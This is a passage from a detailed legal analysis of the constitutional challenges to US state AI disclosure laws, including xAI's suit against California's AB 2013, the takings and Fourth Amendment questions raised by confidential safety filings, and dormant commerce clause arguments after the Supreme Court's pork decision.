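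California's better defense is that the law's text is neutral, since none of the twelve topics mentions bias and a developer must answer the same questions whatever the political leaning of its data. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit declined to consider whether officials had meant to pressure platforms, so xAI can't count on the court to strike down a neutrally worded law because of what the law's supporters hoped it would do.

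### How long is a "high-level summary"?

xAI also claimed that AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague. Under the Due Process Clause, a law must give people fair notice of what it requires and must not leave officials free to enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this rule more strictly to laws that affect speech, because an unclear law may lead people to say more or less than they otherwise would.

xAI complained that it could not tell whether a summary should run to "100 words or 100 pages". AB 2013 does not define "dataset", which might mean one purchased collection or everything on the public internet. The summary must cover the twelve topics but is "not limited to" them, so a developer that addresses all twelve can't be sure it has finished. xAI also pointed to a mismatch in the wording. One part of the law refers to data used to *train* a system, and another to data used in its *development*,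 which xAI considers a much larger group.

Bernal was not persuaded on the early record. He thought the list of topics made "high-level summary" clear enough, and he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint. The Ninth Circuit had upheld laws with no list of factors, so an open-ended list was probably acceptable. He left the difference between training and development to be resolved with later evidence. He declined to decide whether developers must describe systems they license from others, because xAI had not said it had any.

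The uncertainty has so far benefited developers by letting them publish very general summaries, but the state could later declare those summaries inadequate. In January 2026, Sokhansanj reported that the attorney general had not issued guidance or begun enforcement. If the attorney general accepted summaries like OpenAI's, xAI would lose much of its argument that the law is vague and much of its claim that the law exposes trade secrets.

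### The arguments on appeal

xAI filed its opening brief in mid-May 2026 and called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). It argued that commercial speech is speech that does no more than propose a transaction, and that xAI has no economic motive to publish the summaries. LASST replied that the Supreme Court opinion xAI quoted says only that commercial speech is "usually" defined that way. It also pointed out that a drug company has no economic motive to disclose dangerous interactions, yet courts routinely treat such disclosures as commercial.

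xAI also tried to distinguish *Stolfi* because Oregon's drug manufacturers report to a state agency, while AB 2013 requires developers to address the public. LASST responded that Oregon publishes what it receives unless the information is a trade secret. The distinction became harder to sustain on 9 November 2026, when the Ninth Circuit treated SB 253's public reports on companies' own emissions as commercial speech.

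The comparison with *X Corp.* is more promising for xAI, because that decision distinguished a platform's existing policies from its reasons for them. On two topics, AB 2013 requires developers to give something like reasons: how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and why the developer cleaned or modified them. LASST sees no controversy in why developers clean data, and there is none when an engineer removes duplicate entries. But a developer might also filter out material it considers hateful or politically slanted, and explaining that choice publicly would reveal a judgment about speech. A developer can perhaps avoid the problem by saying only that cleaning improves quality, but whether the state would accept that answer depends, again, on how much detail it can demand.

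California defended the summaries as "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It argued that they help people compare systems and see where biases or limitations might come from, and that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

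Several outside groups filed briefs supporting the state. Twenty-eight scholars and organizations, including the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined LASST in asking the Ninth Circuit to go further than Bernal and apply Zauderer review. In a brief summarized in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute argued for a relaxed standard whenever a law helps accurate information about products reach the public. The Center for AI and Digital Policy and a group of AI researchers argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They were concerned partly about benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions.

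xAI's main objection to all this is that consumers care about how a model performs, not about what went into it. It already publishes "model cards" with test results and says only competitors have the expertise to use information about datasets. LASST gave several examples of customers who might use it. A hospital might need to know whether a product creates a privacy risk, and a financial adviser might worry that a developer has trained a model on inside information. These are professional uses with legal consequences, so they answer the charge that California is only satisfying "consumer curiosity".

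Some of LASST's other examples are less convincing. It argued that the summaries would help parents learn whether developers had trained chatbots on datasets known to contain child sexual abuse material. A summary that names a specific dataset might do that, but one that says "public internet data" would not. If California accepts more general summaries, it is easier to show that the burden is small but harder to show that the summaries achieve much.

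xAI has the opposite problem. It says the same information is nearly useless to customers and extremely valuable to rivals. Both could be true of technical details about data cleaning, but the claim is hard to believe of a statement that a model's training data included medical journals.

### The argument of 18 November 2026

Judges Rawlinson, Smith and Forrest heard the appeal. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. It is a fair question about Bernal's reasoning, because almost any fact about a company could help someone choose a product, as the Ninth Circuit itself pointed out in *X Corp.*

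California could answer with the climate ruling, which depended on whether a disclosure concerned the company's own operations. Training data fits that description fairly well, since the developer chooses, holds and processes it. The hardest items are those that depend on other people's affairs. A developer that has copied billions of web pages can't know who owns each one, much as a company can't know exactly what its suppliers emit. But AB 2013 requires only a summary, and a developer can easily say whether such a collection contains some copyrighted or personal material, because it almost certainly does.

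### What each holding would mean for other disclosure laws

If the panel decides that the summaries are not commercial speech, California will have to satisfy strict scrutiny and will probably lose. Transformer warns that nearly any disclosure law could then be at risk, including those unrelated to AI. Even SB 53's requirement to publish a model's release date and supported languages might be hard to defend. The panel would have trouble reconciling such a broad holding with *Stolfi* and the emissions ruling, but it might rule more narrowly, objecting only to the two topics about the developer's purposes.

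A ruling that agreed with Bernal on intermediate scrutiny would leave AB 2013 in force for now but make similar laws harder to defend, because states would need to justify each item they required. They should be able to do this for facts with an obvious use to buyers, such as whether the training data included personal information. It would be harder for facts that mainly interest researchers or regulators, because a developer could argue that the state should collect those privately. Legislatures would therefore have good reason to gather evidence about who will use a disclosure before they require it.

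A ruling that applied *Zauderer* review would help states most, because it would make factual statements about an AI product much easier to require. It would also confirm that this lenient test covers documents on a company's website as well as labels and advertisements. The D.C. Circuit rejected that view in the conflict-minerals case. The ruling would be much less helpful to states that want to require predictions or opinions. xAI could ask the Supreme Court to limit *Zauderer* to misleading advertising, but Sokhansanj notes that the Court recently declined to reconsider the doctrine in a dispute over cigarette warnings. *Stolfi* also adds uncertainty because a request to pause that decision was pending at the Supreme Court when LASST filed its brief in July 2026.

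The panel could also avoid most of these questions. It might affirm because xAI has not shown what the law would force it to reveal, or return the case to Bernal with instructions to put the burden on California. If the panel found the law too vague, the legislature could define "dataset" and say how much detail a summary needs. Other states' disclosure laws would be largely unaffected. Bernal has paused the case until the appeal ends, so a narrow ruling would send both sides back to the district court to gather the evidence he found missing.

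## Does it matter that a report is confidential or contains trade secrets?

Both matter. A disclosure law may be easier to defend under the First Amendment if companies report to an agency rather than to the public, although courts will still review it. Trade secrets raise a separate question under the Fifth Amendment, because a state that makes a company publish a trade secret may have to compensate the company. The Ninth Circuit considered both questions in a case about drug prices.

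### Does the First Amendment apply to a report that goes to an agency?

Oregon passed a drug-price law in 2018. It covers drugs that cost at least $100 for a month's supply or a shorter course of treatment, if the price rose by 10 percent or more in the previous calendar year. The manufacturer must report the drug's price history, costs, revenue and profit to a state agency, along with the "factors that contributed to the price increase". The agency posts the reports on its website but leaves out trade secrets, unless it decides that the public interest requires disclosing them.

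PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, persuaded a district judge that the law violated the First and Fifth Amendments. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel reversed both rulings in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025).

Judge Lucy Koh's majority opinion distinguishes laws that make a company address the public, such as Berkeley's cell-phone notice, from laws that make it report to an agency, even if the agency later publishes the report. Governments rely heavily on such reports. For example, chemical manufacturers report to the EPA, and medical device makers report injuries to the FDA.

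PhRMA argued that strict scrutiny applies to every such report unless it qualifies as commercial speech. Oregon argued that strict scrutiny should apply only when a report makes a company state a political or ideological position. Koh preferred Oregon's approach, partly because two other federal appeals courts had used it for reports to tax and securities regulators. She also relied on *Riley*, the case about charity fundraisers. The Supreme Court had suggested there that the state could itself publish the financial forms that fundraisers file, which would make little sense if the forms were presumptively unconstitutional.

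The panel did not adopt Oregon's approach, however, because it concluded that the law would survive even under PhRMA's. It treated the reports as commercial speech because they give buyers economic information about particular drugs. It applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted that Oregon had a substantial interest in reducing the manufacturers' advantage in information. Oregon offered no evidence in its summary judgment briefing that the law lowered prices, but the panel said Oregon did not need any. The panel reasoned that the law's purpose was to inform buyers and help them negotiate, and that publishing the information would do that as a matter of common sense.

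Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting in part, thought Oregon could probably require basic facts such as a drug's past prices, but not an account of why the manufacturer raised them. He wrote that a Ford dealer does not tell the buyer of a pickup truck how Ford's managers expect competitors to price their trucks. Koh replied that a manufacturer can report the factors it considered "as a matter of historical fact", without giving an opinion. Oregon had also told the court that it would be enough to list "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return".

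PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to hear the case on 20 February 2026, after the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear it. In its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), xAI warned that the ruling has no limiting principle. On xAI's reading, a state could make Hermès disclose how it chooses who may buy a Birkin bag, because shoppers might like to know. The Ninth Circuit has since enforced one limit in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, its 9 November 2026 ruling on California's climate laws, by treating reports on suppliers' emissions as noncommercial speech.

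On 22 June 2026, the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether the Court should take PhRMA's case. According to *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026), the Court makes this request in only about a dozen cases a term, so it is a sign of real interest. *Stolfi* binds federal district judges in California unless the Court reverses it.

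*Stolfi* is less useful to California for documents that developers must publish themselves. In *xAI v. Bonta*, Judge Bernal found that AB 2013 makes developers address the public directly (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). SB 53 also does this by requiring safety frameworks and transparency reports, but its incident reports and internal-use summaries go to a state agency.

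Confidentiality could even weaken the state's defense under PhRMA's approach. Oregon's reports counted as commercial speech because they informed buyers, but customers learn nothing from a report that only a state office may read. A court might therefore treat a confidential filing as noncommercial speech and apply strict scrutiny, even though the filing burdens the company less than a public report would. Koh identified a similar problem with Form 990, on which charities report their activities and finances to the Internal Revenue Service. The form would probably face strict scrutiny under PhRMA's approach because charities are not selling anything.

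That result would be hard to defend for incident reports, which resemble the chemical-spill and transport-accident reports that governments have long required. A challenge to incident reporting would give the Ninth Circuit a good reason to adopt Oregon's approach. The internal-use summaries are more vulnerable to challenge because they contain more judgment, and the court has already applied strict scrutiny to confidential assessments in the children's design code case. Koh attributed the strict scrutiny to the political opinions those assessments required, so California would have to persuade a court that an assessment of catastrophic risk is a technical judgment.

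### What donor lists show about confidential filings

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a confidential reporting duty by a vote of 6–3. California had required charities to give the attorney general a federal tax schedule listing the names and addresses of their major donors. The state said it needed the lists to detect fraud and did not intend to publish them.

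The Court held that reporting can discourage people from supporting a cause even when only the state receives the report. California had also exposed nearly 2,000 of the confidential lists on its website. Chief Justice John Roberts applied exacting scrutiny, which requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and an important government interest. The law must also be narrowly tailored, though it need not be the least restrictive option.

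California's requirement failed because it was not narrowly tailored. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, and nearly all had to file the schedule, but the state had little evidence that it used the schedules to begin investigations. It could instead have requested the schedule only from charities it had reason to suspect.

The case concerned freedom of association, not compelled speech, as Koh pointed out in *Stolfi*. An AI developer's incident report does not identify people who support a cause, so exacting scrutiny would not ordinarily apply. But a developer could still argue that the state is collecting sensitive material it never uses. California and New York could answer this well if their offices read the reports, follow up on them and keep records showing that they do. They also have far fewer companies to monitor, and a state can't easily wait until it suspects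 a problem before asking about a model that a developer uses only in-house.

### When is forced disclosure of a trade secret a taking?

A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Publishing it can therefore destroy the property even if the government acquires nothing.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets that state law recognizes as property. Patents may not receive the same protection, according to Lawfare.

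Monsanto had to give the EPA health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides for sale. Congress changed the secrecy rules twice, so the Court asked what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law said | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | Nothing about disclosure | No |
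| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | The EPA could not publish data that the company had marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| After the 1978 amendments | The EPA could publish health, safety and environmental data | No |

Monsanto had an explicit promise of secrecy only for the middle group of data. After 1978, it knew the terms and could have kept its data secret by selling only abroad, so the Court called submitting the data a voluntary exchange for the right to sell in the United States. The result for the earliest data is more surprising, because the law did not address disclosure when Monsanto submitted it. The Court reasoned that pesticides had long been a subject of public concern and regulation, so Monsanto should have foreseen that the government might decide to publish the data.

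The First Circuit was more protective of companies in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and officials could publish the lists if that might reduce risks to public health. The companies won, even though tobacco is at least as controversial as pesticides. They had guarded their recipes carefully, and the ingredient lists they gave the federal government did not reveal which ingredients were in each brand. The lead opinion also doubted that permission to sell a legal product is a benefit a state can exchange for a company's secrets.

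*Reilly* and *Monsanto* are not easy to reconcile, because Massachusetts had also announced its terms in advance. One difference is the type of information. *Monsanto* concerned test data on a product's hazards, and Congress had exempted manufacturing processes from the 1978 disclosure rule. *Reilly* concerned a brand's full list of ingredients, which is much closer to a recipe.

### Why the claims failed in Oregon and California

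PhRMA's takings claim in *Stolfi* was hard to win because it was a facial challenge, which required PhRMA to show that Oregon would take property every time it published a trade secret in the public interest. Oregon had never published one on that basis. Manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, and more than 10,500 claims by December 2023. The Ninth Circuit still allowed PhRMA to sue because the state had not ruled out publishing the secrets.

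Courts recognize two kinds of taking. In a *per se* taking, the government physically acquires property or, at least for land, a regulation eliminates all of its economic value. The owner is then entitled to compensation without a balancing of interests. For most other regulations, courts decide whether there is a taking by weighing three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Company v. New York City* (1978): the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, the economic harm, and the character of the government's action.

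PhRMA argued that disclosure was a per se taking because a trade secret loses its value as a secret once everyone knows it. xAI later made the same argument in its brief supporting PhRMA, quoting Judge Bruce Selya, who wrote in *Reilly* that he saw "no principled reason" to exclude trade secrets from the per se rule. The argument is strong for a secret consisting of a single fact. But the Supreme Court had referred to the *Penn Central* factors in *Monsanto*, and the Ninth Circuit followed *Monsanto*. The panel also noted that an agency might publish only part of a secret compilation and leave the rest valuable.

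All three factors favored Oregon. The drug industry is heavily regulated, and Oregon had allowed officials to disclose trade secrets in the public interest since it adopted its trade-secrets statute in 1987. Judge Bea relied on that history when he agreed with the majority on this claim. A state without a similar rule would have a weaker case. On the other two factors, the harm would vary from secret to secret, and some public interests could clearly outweigh a company's interest in secrecy.

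PhRMA's best precedent was *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The federal government had required raisin growers to hand over 47 percent of their crop in exchange for permission to sell the rest. The Supreme Court held that selling raisins is not a special government benefit, so the growers had not made a voluntary exchange like Monsanto's. But the Court distinguished laws that make sellers of hazardous substances disclose the hazards. California could compare its AI laws to those, though the comparison would fit SB 53, which concerns mass casualties, better than AB 2013, which applies to any generative AI system offered to the public.

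xAI's claim against AB 2013 failed at an earlier step, because xAI had not identified a secret that the law would make it publish. Judge Bernal accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, in an order quoted by Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*. But xAI's complaint admitted that AI companies use many of the same datasets. PPC Land reports that it did not allege that xAI's own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

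xAI could try to fix this by describing its secrets to the court under seal. The more specific the secret, though, the easier it is for California to reply that a "high-level summary" does not have to include it. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives the example of a new rule of thumb for filtering data. A developer can say that it filters its datasets without revealing the rule.

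If xAI does identify a secret that the law covers, a central question will be what regulation it should have expected. California argued that a generative AI company should have expected more regulation even though the technology is new. xAI replied that no trade secret would be safe if that were enough. xAI has the better argument for data it gathered before AB 2013 became law in September 2024. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court relied on a long history of pesticide regulation, and generative AI had no such history when xAI started work in 2023. The law also covers systems released since 2022, and a developer can't withdraw from a market retroactively. For anything developed after September 2024, xAI knew the law's disclosure terms, as Monsanto knew those of the pesticide law after 1978.

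Even a successful taking claim might not stop a disclosure. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said courts generally have no basis for blocking a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. PhRMA had dropped its request for an injunction and asked only for a declaration. A First Amendment claim is more useful to a company that wants to keep its secrets, because a court can block the law before anyone publishes them.

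### Can a state demand the full documents?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to keep the full version of a redacted document for five years. A state official who doubts a redaction may want to see the full version, but the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, limits how the official can get it.

The main case is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because operators could not take an objection to a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, without first risking punishment. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the records.

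*Patel* gives companies little protection. The officer can issue a subpoena without showing probable cause that the hotel broke a law, and the hotel can then ask a judge to cancel it. The police need not wait in an emergency. The Court has also allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms and mining, but AI development would be hard to add to that list, since the Court refused to add hotels despite their long history of regulation.

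Routine reports are different because the law specifies in advance what the company must file, and no officer comes to search for it. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected banks' Fourth Amendment challenge to federal rules on reporting large currency transactions. *Patel* is therefore more relevant to a demand for an unredacted safety framework than to the duty to report an incident.

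A company may also want a federal court to review a state's subpoena. On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously made that easier for some organizations in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, an anti-abortion pregnancy center, for its donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers. According to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court* (2026), the state wanted to ask a sample of donors whether they had wrongly believed the center provided abortions.

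The Court held that the subpoena injured the center as soon as the state issued it, because the subpoena could deter donors (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*). The center could therefore sue in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce the subpoena. The ruling concerned only the center's right to sue, so it did not settle whether New Jersey could obtain the donors' names.

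An AI developer could cite *First Choice* to challenge a subpoena early, but it would need to show a similar injury. A demand for test results does not obviously discourage anyone from associating with the company. A nonprofit that evaluates AI models would have a much better claim if a state demanded the names of its donors.

### How redaction and secrecy help defend a law

The right to redact gives SB 53 and the RAISE Act a strong defense against takings claims. A developer can't easily argue that a law forces it to publish its trade secrets when the law lets it remove them. AB 2013 lacks this kind of provision, which Sokhansanj calls a "safety valve". A developer could still bring a claim if a state rejected a particular redaction, but the court would then consider only that redaction, not the whole statute.

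The exemptions from public-records laws have a similar effect for confidential filings, but they also create an obligation. Under *Monsanto*, an explicit promise of secrecy gives a company a reasonable expectation of it. If a state later published a trade secret from an incident report, the developer would have a better claim than Monsanto had for its earliest data, which it submitted when the law did not address secrecy. A legislature that wanted to make the filings public would be safer applying the change only to future filings.

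Sharing the filings within government can also endanger trade secrets. According to *Monsanto*, an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no duty to protect it. If California's emergency office sent an incident report to an agency with weaker secrecy rules, that agency might release it. SB 53 requires officials to consider that risk but does not require the recipient to keep the report confidential. A written agreement with the recipient would reduce the risk.

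Redaction is less useful against a compelled-speech claim. A developer that objects to stating its opinion about catastrophic risk usually can't redact that opinion as a trade secret, because it objects to expressing the view, not to losing a competitive advantage. The developer must also describe and justify any redactions, which compels more speech, though mostly factual speech. Still, a state that has to show its law is no more extensive than necessary can point out that the law lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the published version.

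Heavy redaction could also weaken the state's defense. Oregon's manufacturers claimed an average of more than four trade secrets per report. If AI developers redacted as freely, a challenger could argue that the published documents contain too little information to advance the state's interest. The state can avoid that problem by contesting poorly justified redactions, and courts would then have specific trade-secret claims to decide.

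## Does regulating developers nationwide violate the dormant commerce clause?

A state law that requires only disclosure probably doesn't violate the dormant commerce clause. A developer that sells the same model in every state can argue that one state's rules regulate the whole country, whether or not those rules compel speech or expose trade secrets. But the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). They are most plausible for a developer that has no practical way to keep its model out of the state.

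### Discrimination, outside conduct and excessive burdens

The dormant commerce clause limits state laws even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Challengers bring three kinds of claim.

At its core, the doctrine bars a state from discriminating against out-of-state competitors to protect its own businesses. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), New York had barred milk from out-of-state farmers unless they had received the minimum price that New York guaranteed its own farmers. The rule worked like a tariff by preventing farmers with lower costs from undercutting New York farmers, and the Supreme Court refused to enforce it.

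Challengers also claim that a state is controlling conduct wholly outside its borders, which lawyers call extraterritorial regulation. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), Connecticut required out-of-state beer merchants to affirm that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighboring states. The Supreme Court struck the law down and criticized its "practical effect" on sales elsewhere. Challengers have since cited that phrase against many laws that never mention another state.

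The last claim relies on Pike balancing, named after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes inside the state, which would have forced it to spend $200,000 on a packing plant it did not need. The Court ruled against Arizona, saying that an even-handed law is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

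### What the Supreme Court decided about pork

In November 2018, about 63 percent of California voters approved Proposition 12. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs confined too tightly to lie down, stand up or turn around, or from their immediate offspring. California buys about 13 percent of the country's pork, and almost all of it comes from out of state, so the rule mostly affects farms in states such as Iowa and North Carolina.

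Two farm organizations sued. They estimated that new housing and lost productivity would cost farmers between $290 million and $348 million, and that production costs at the farm would rise by 9.2 percent. The lower courts dismissed the suit before trial, so in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court had to decide whether these allegations, if true, would amount to a violation of the dormant commerce clause.

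The producers admitted that Proposition 12 treats California farms the same as any others, so they could not claim discrimination. They argued instead that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained in the majority opinion that the Court had objected to the laws in the milk and beer cases because they deprived outside sellers of a competitive advantage. He also pointed out that income taxes, environmental rules and libel laws change behavior in other states, so the producers' rule would have endangered many ordinary laws.

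The Court left some territorial limits in place. A footnote in the opinion discusses *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), in which four justices refused to enforce an Illinois law on corporate takeovers partly because it directly regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. Proposition 12 was different because it covered only pork that companies chose to sell in California.

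The rule against extraterritorial state regulation may have survived *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, although Denning (2023) subtitled an article on the case "Extraterritoriality Is Dead, Long Live the Dormant Commerce Clause". In 2025 the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law that controlled the prices drug manufacturers charged wholesalers, even in sales outside Minnesota, if the drugs eventually reached a patient in the state. State laws are therefore still vulnerable if they set the terms of out-of-state sales, but usually not if they only influence business elsewhere.

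### How the justices divided over Pike balancing

The vote on Pike balancing was much closer. The justices disagreed about whether a court can weigh a financial burden against a moral benefit such as preventing cruelty. They also disagreed about whether the producers had alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, which a challenger must show before a court weighs burdens against benefits.

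| Justices | Can a court weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Result they favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the suit |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the suit |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the suit |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send it back to the Ninth Circuit |

The producers lost 5–4. Six justices thought a court could weigh the law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, so Pike balancing survived. Five thought the burden was substantial. But the producers needed five justices to agree with them on both questions, and only four did.

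Gorsuch's argument about the burden relied on *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978). Maryland had barred oil producers from running gas stations. The state had no oil producers, so the ban fell entirely on outsiders, but the Supreme Court upheld it because other out-of-state companies could run the stations instead. The Court reasoned that the Constitution protects the interstate market, not any company's preferred way of doing business. Gorsuch thought pork farmers had similar choices, since they could give all their pigs more room, keep the California pork separate, or stop selling in California.

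Chief Justice John Roberts answered that some farmers did not have those choices. According to the producers, the industry mixes pork from so many farms that even farmers who did not want to sell in California would have to comply. Roberts thought this harmed the market and not just particular firms. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the costs were heavy and fell mainly outside California, but saw no way to compare them with voters' moral objection to animal cruelty.

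Barrett's reasoning might not protect an AI safety law. States defend these laws as ways to prevent deaths and property damage, which courts and agencies often measure in money. A developer that proved a substantial burden might therefore persuade a majority to weigh that burden against the law's benefits.

### From adult websites to captions on CNN

Courts were once much more suspicious of state rules for the internet. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge in Manhattan blocked a New York law against sending sexual material to minors online. A website could not tell where its visitors were, so a publisher in another state could obey New York's law only by changing what everyone saw. The judge also thought the internet, like the railroads, needed uniform national rules.

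The Second Circuit reasoned similarly in *American Booksellers Foundation v. Dean* (2003), holding that Vermont could not enforce a comparable law against the websites that had sued. That precedent still binds federal district judges in New York and would help a developer challenging the RAISE Act, though a judge would have to consider how much of it remains good law after *Ross*.

In *Greater L.A. Agency on Deafness v. CNN* (2014), a group representing people with hearing loss argued that California's disability law required CNN to caption the videos on its website. CNN ran a single national website from Georgia, but the Ninth Circuit still rejected CNN's dormant commerce clause argument because the company could offer captions to visitors in California and leave the site unchanged for everyone else.

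Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh developed this point into a general test in *State Regulation of Online Behavior*. They argue that a state may regulate an online service if the service can use geolocation to tell, fairly reliably, which state a user is in. Because geolocation is imperfect, the state should require only reasonable attempts at it. In a follow-up, *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, they found support for their approach in *Ross*, the pork decision. *Ross* also quotes an earlier article by Goldsmith and Alan Sykes listing the many ordinary state laws that affect people elsewhere.

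The Ninth Circuit still enforces a territorial limit. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), it struck down part of a California law that gave artists a royalty when someone resold their work. The law covered even a sale in New York whose only link to California was that the seller lived there, whereas CNN's captions were for people watching in California.

None of these cases involved a duty to report on a company's own practices. X Corp. challenged such a duty in 2023, and its complaint against AB 587, California's content-moderation reporting law, included a dormant commerce clause claim. But Judge Shubb's order shows that X sought a preliminary injunction only on its First Amendment and Section 230 claims. The state's brief on appeal (Bonta, Patterson and colleagues' *Answering Brief* (2024)) lists no commerce clause issue, and the parties settled before any court ruled on the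 claim. The Ninth Circuit also did not reach the commerce clause in its climate disclosure ruling.

### The argument that one state regulates the whole country

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, has argued that many state AI laws go too far. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the firm, argues that states should punish harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud, and leave the regulation of model development to Congress.

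The argument that these laws violate the dormant commerce clause starts from how developers work. A company in Seattle trains and tests one model there and offers it everywhere. It can't write a safety framework about the model's risks in New York alone, because New York requires an account of the model and the company as a whole. If New York demands more detail than any other state, the company will probably write one framework that satisfies New York and publish it nationwide, so the strictest state sets national policy.

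Perault and Ramaswamy also say that developers lack the choices that pork farmers had. A developer can't easily leave a state, because users can get around location blocks. It can't keep the California product separate, because there is only one model. And it may be unable to pass the cost on to customers who use the model for free. The problem is worst for a developer that releases its model's weights for anyone to download, since it can't control where other people run it.

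Their last point is the strongest because it closely matches what persuaded Roberts in *Ross*. A farmer whose pork might end up in California had to follow California's rules, and a developer whose downloadable model ends up in New York might likewise have to follow New York's. The RAISE Act covers models "deployed" or "operating" partly in New York, so it might apply to a developer just because someone else decided to run a copy there.

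Some of their other arguments don't fit the enacted laws well. They wrote in September 2025 about an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which could have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act has no such rule. They also worried mainly about startups, but both acts impose their heaviest duties only on large frontier developers, and neither imposes any duties on a startup that has never started training a frontier model.

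Others argue that AI differs from farming. The R Street Institute contends in *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* that AI affects interstate commerce and speech far more than older technologies did. Kevin Frazier suggests in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) that some state AI laws may violate a ban on extraterritorial legislation that comes partly from other clauses of the Constitution. Justice Brett Kavanaugh similarly suggested in *Ross* that laws like Proposition 12 might also conflict with the Import-Export Clause, the Privileges and Immunities Clause or the Full Faith and Credit Clause, but no other justice joined his opinion.

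### What defenders of state laws reply

The Harvard Law Review essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* replies that arguments like these depend on an outdated picture of the internet. AI companies already adapt their products to different privacy and consumer laws, so a state rule need not change the product everywhere. The essay cites *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring some pornography sites to verify users' ages and acknowledged how much the internet had changed. But *Paxton* was a First Amendment case, and the Court did not rule on the commerce clause.

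This reply works better for rules about what a product does than for rules about what its developer must publish. A chatbot can use geolocation to show a warning only to users in California. Geolocation helps little with a safety framework, because the document would describe the same model and company wherever people read it.

A state can defend a disclosure law more directly, because publishing one document nationwide does not require a developer to change its model anywhere. A company that writes a single framework to satisfy the strictest state has chosen the cheapest way to comply, and under *Exxon* the Commerce Clause does not protect a company's preferred method of operation.

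Gorsuch also answered the complaint about the size of California's market. He reasoned that if a law were invalid because companies can't afford to leave the state, Wyoming could regulate more freely than California, although the Constitution treats them as equals. He added that the pork industry should ask Congress for a national rule, which Congress had repeatedly declined to adopt. The AI industry has had a similar experience in Congress. Farlow notes in *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"* that the Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to remove from a larger bill a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.

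Some critics of broad state laws accept that courts have become less willing to strike them down under the dormant commerce clause. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), which warns that large states can impose their preferences on the national economy, described *Ross* as part of a significant judicial retreat. The suit over Colorado's AI act also includes commerce claims, so courts may soon have to apply *Ross* to an AI law.

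### A developer in California and a developer in Seattle

Suppose two large frontier developers, one in San Francisco and the other in Seattle, offer their models nationwide. SB 53 requires both to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents.

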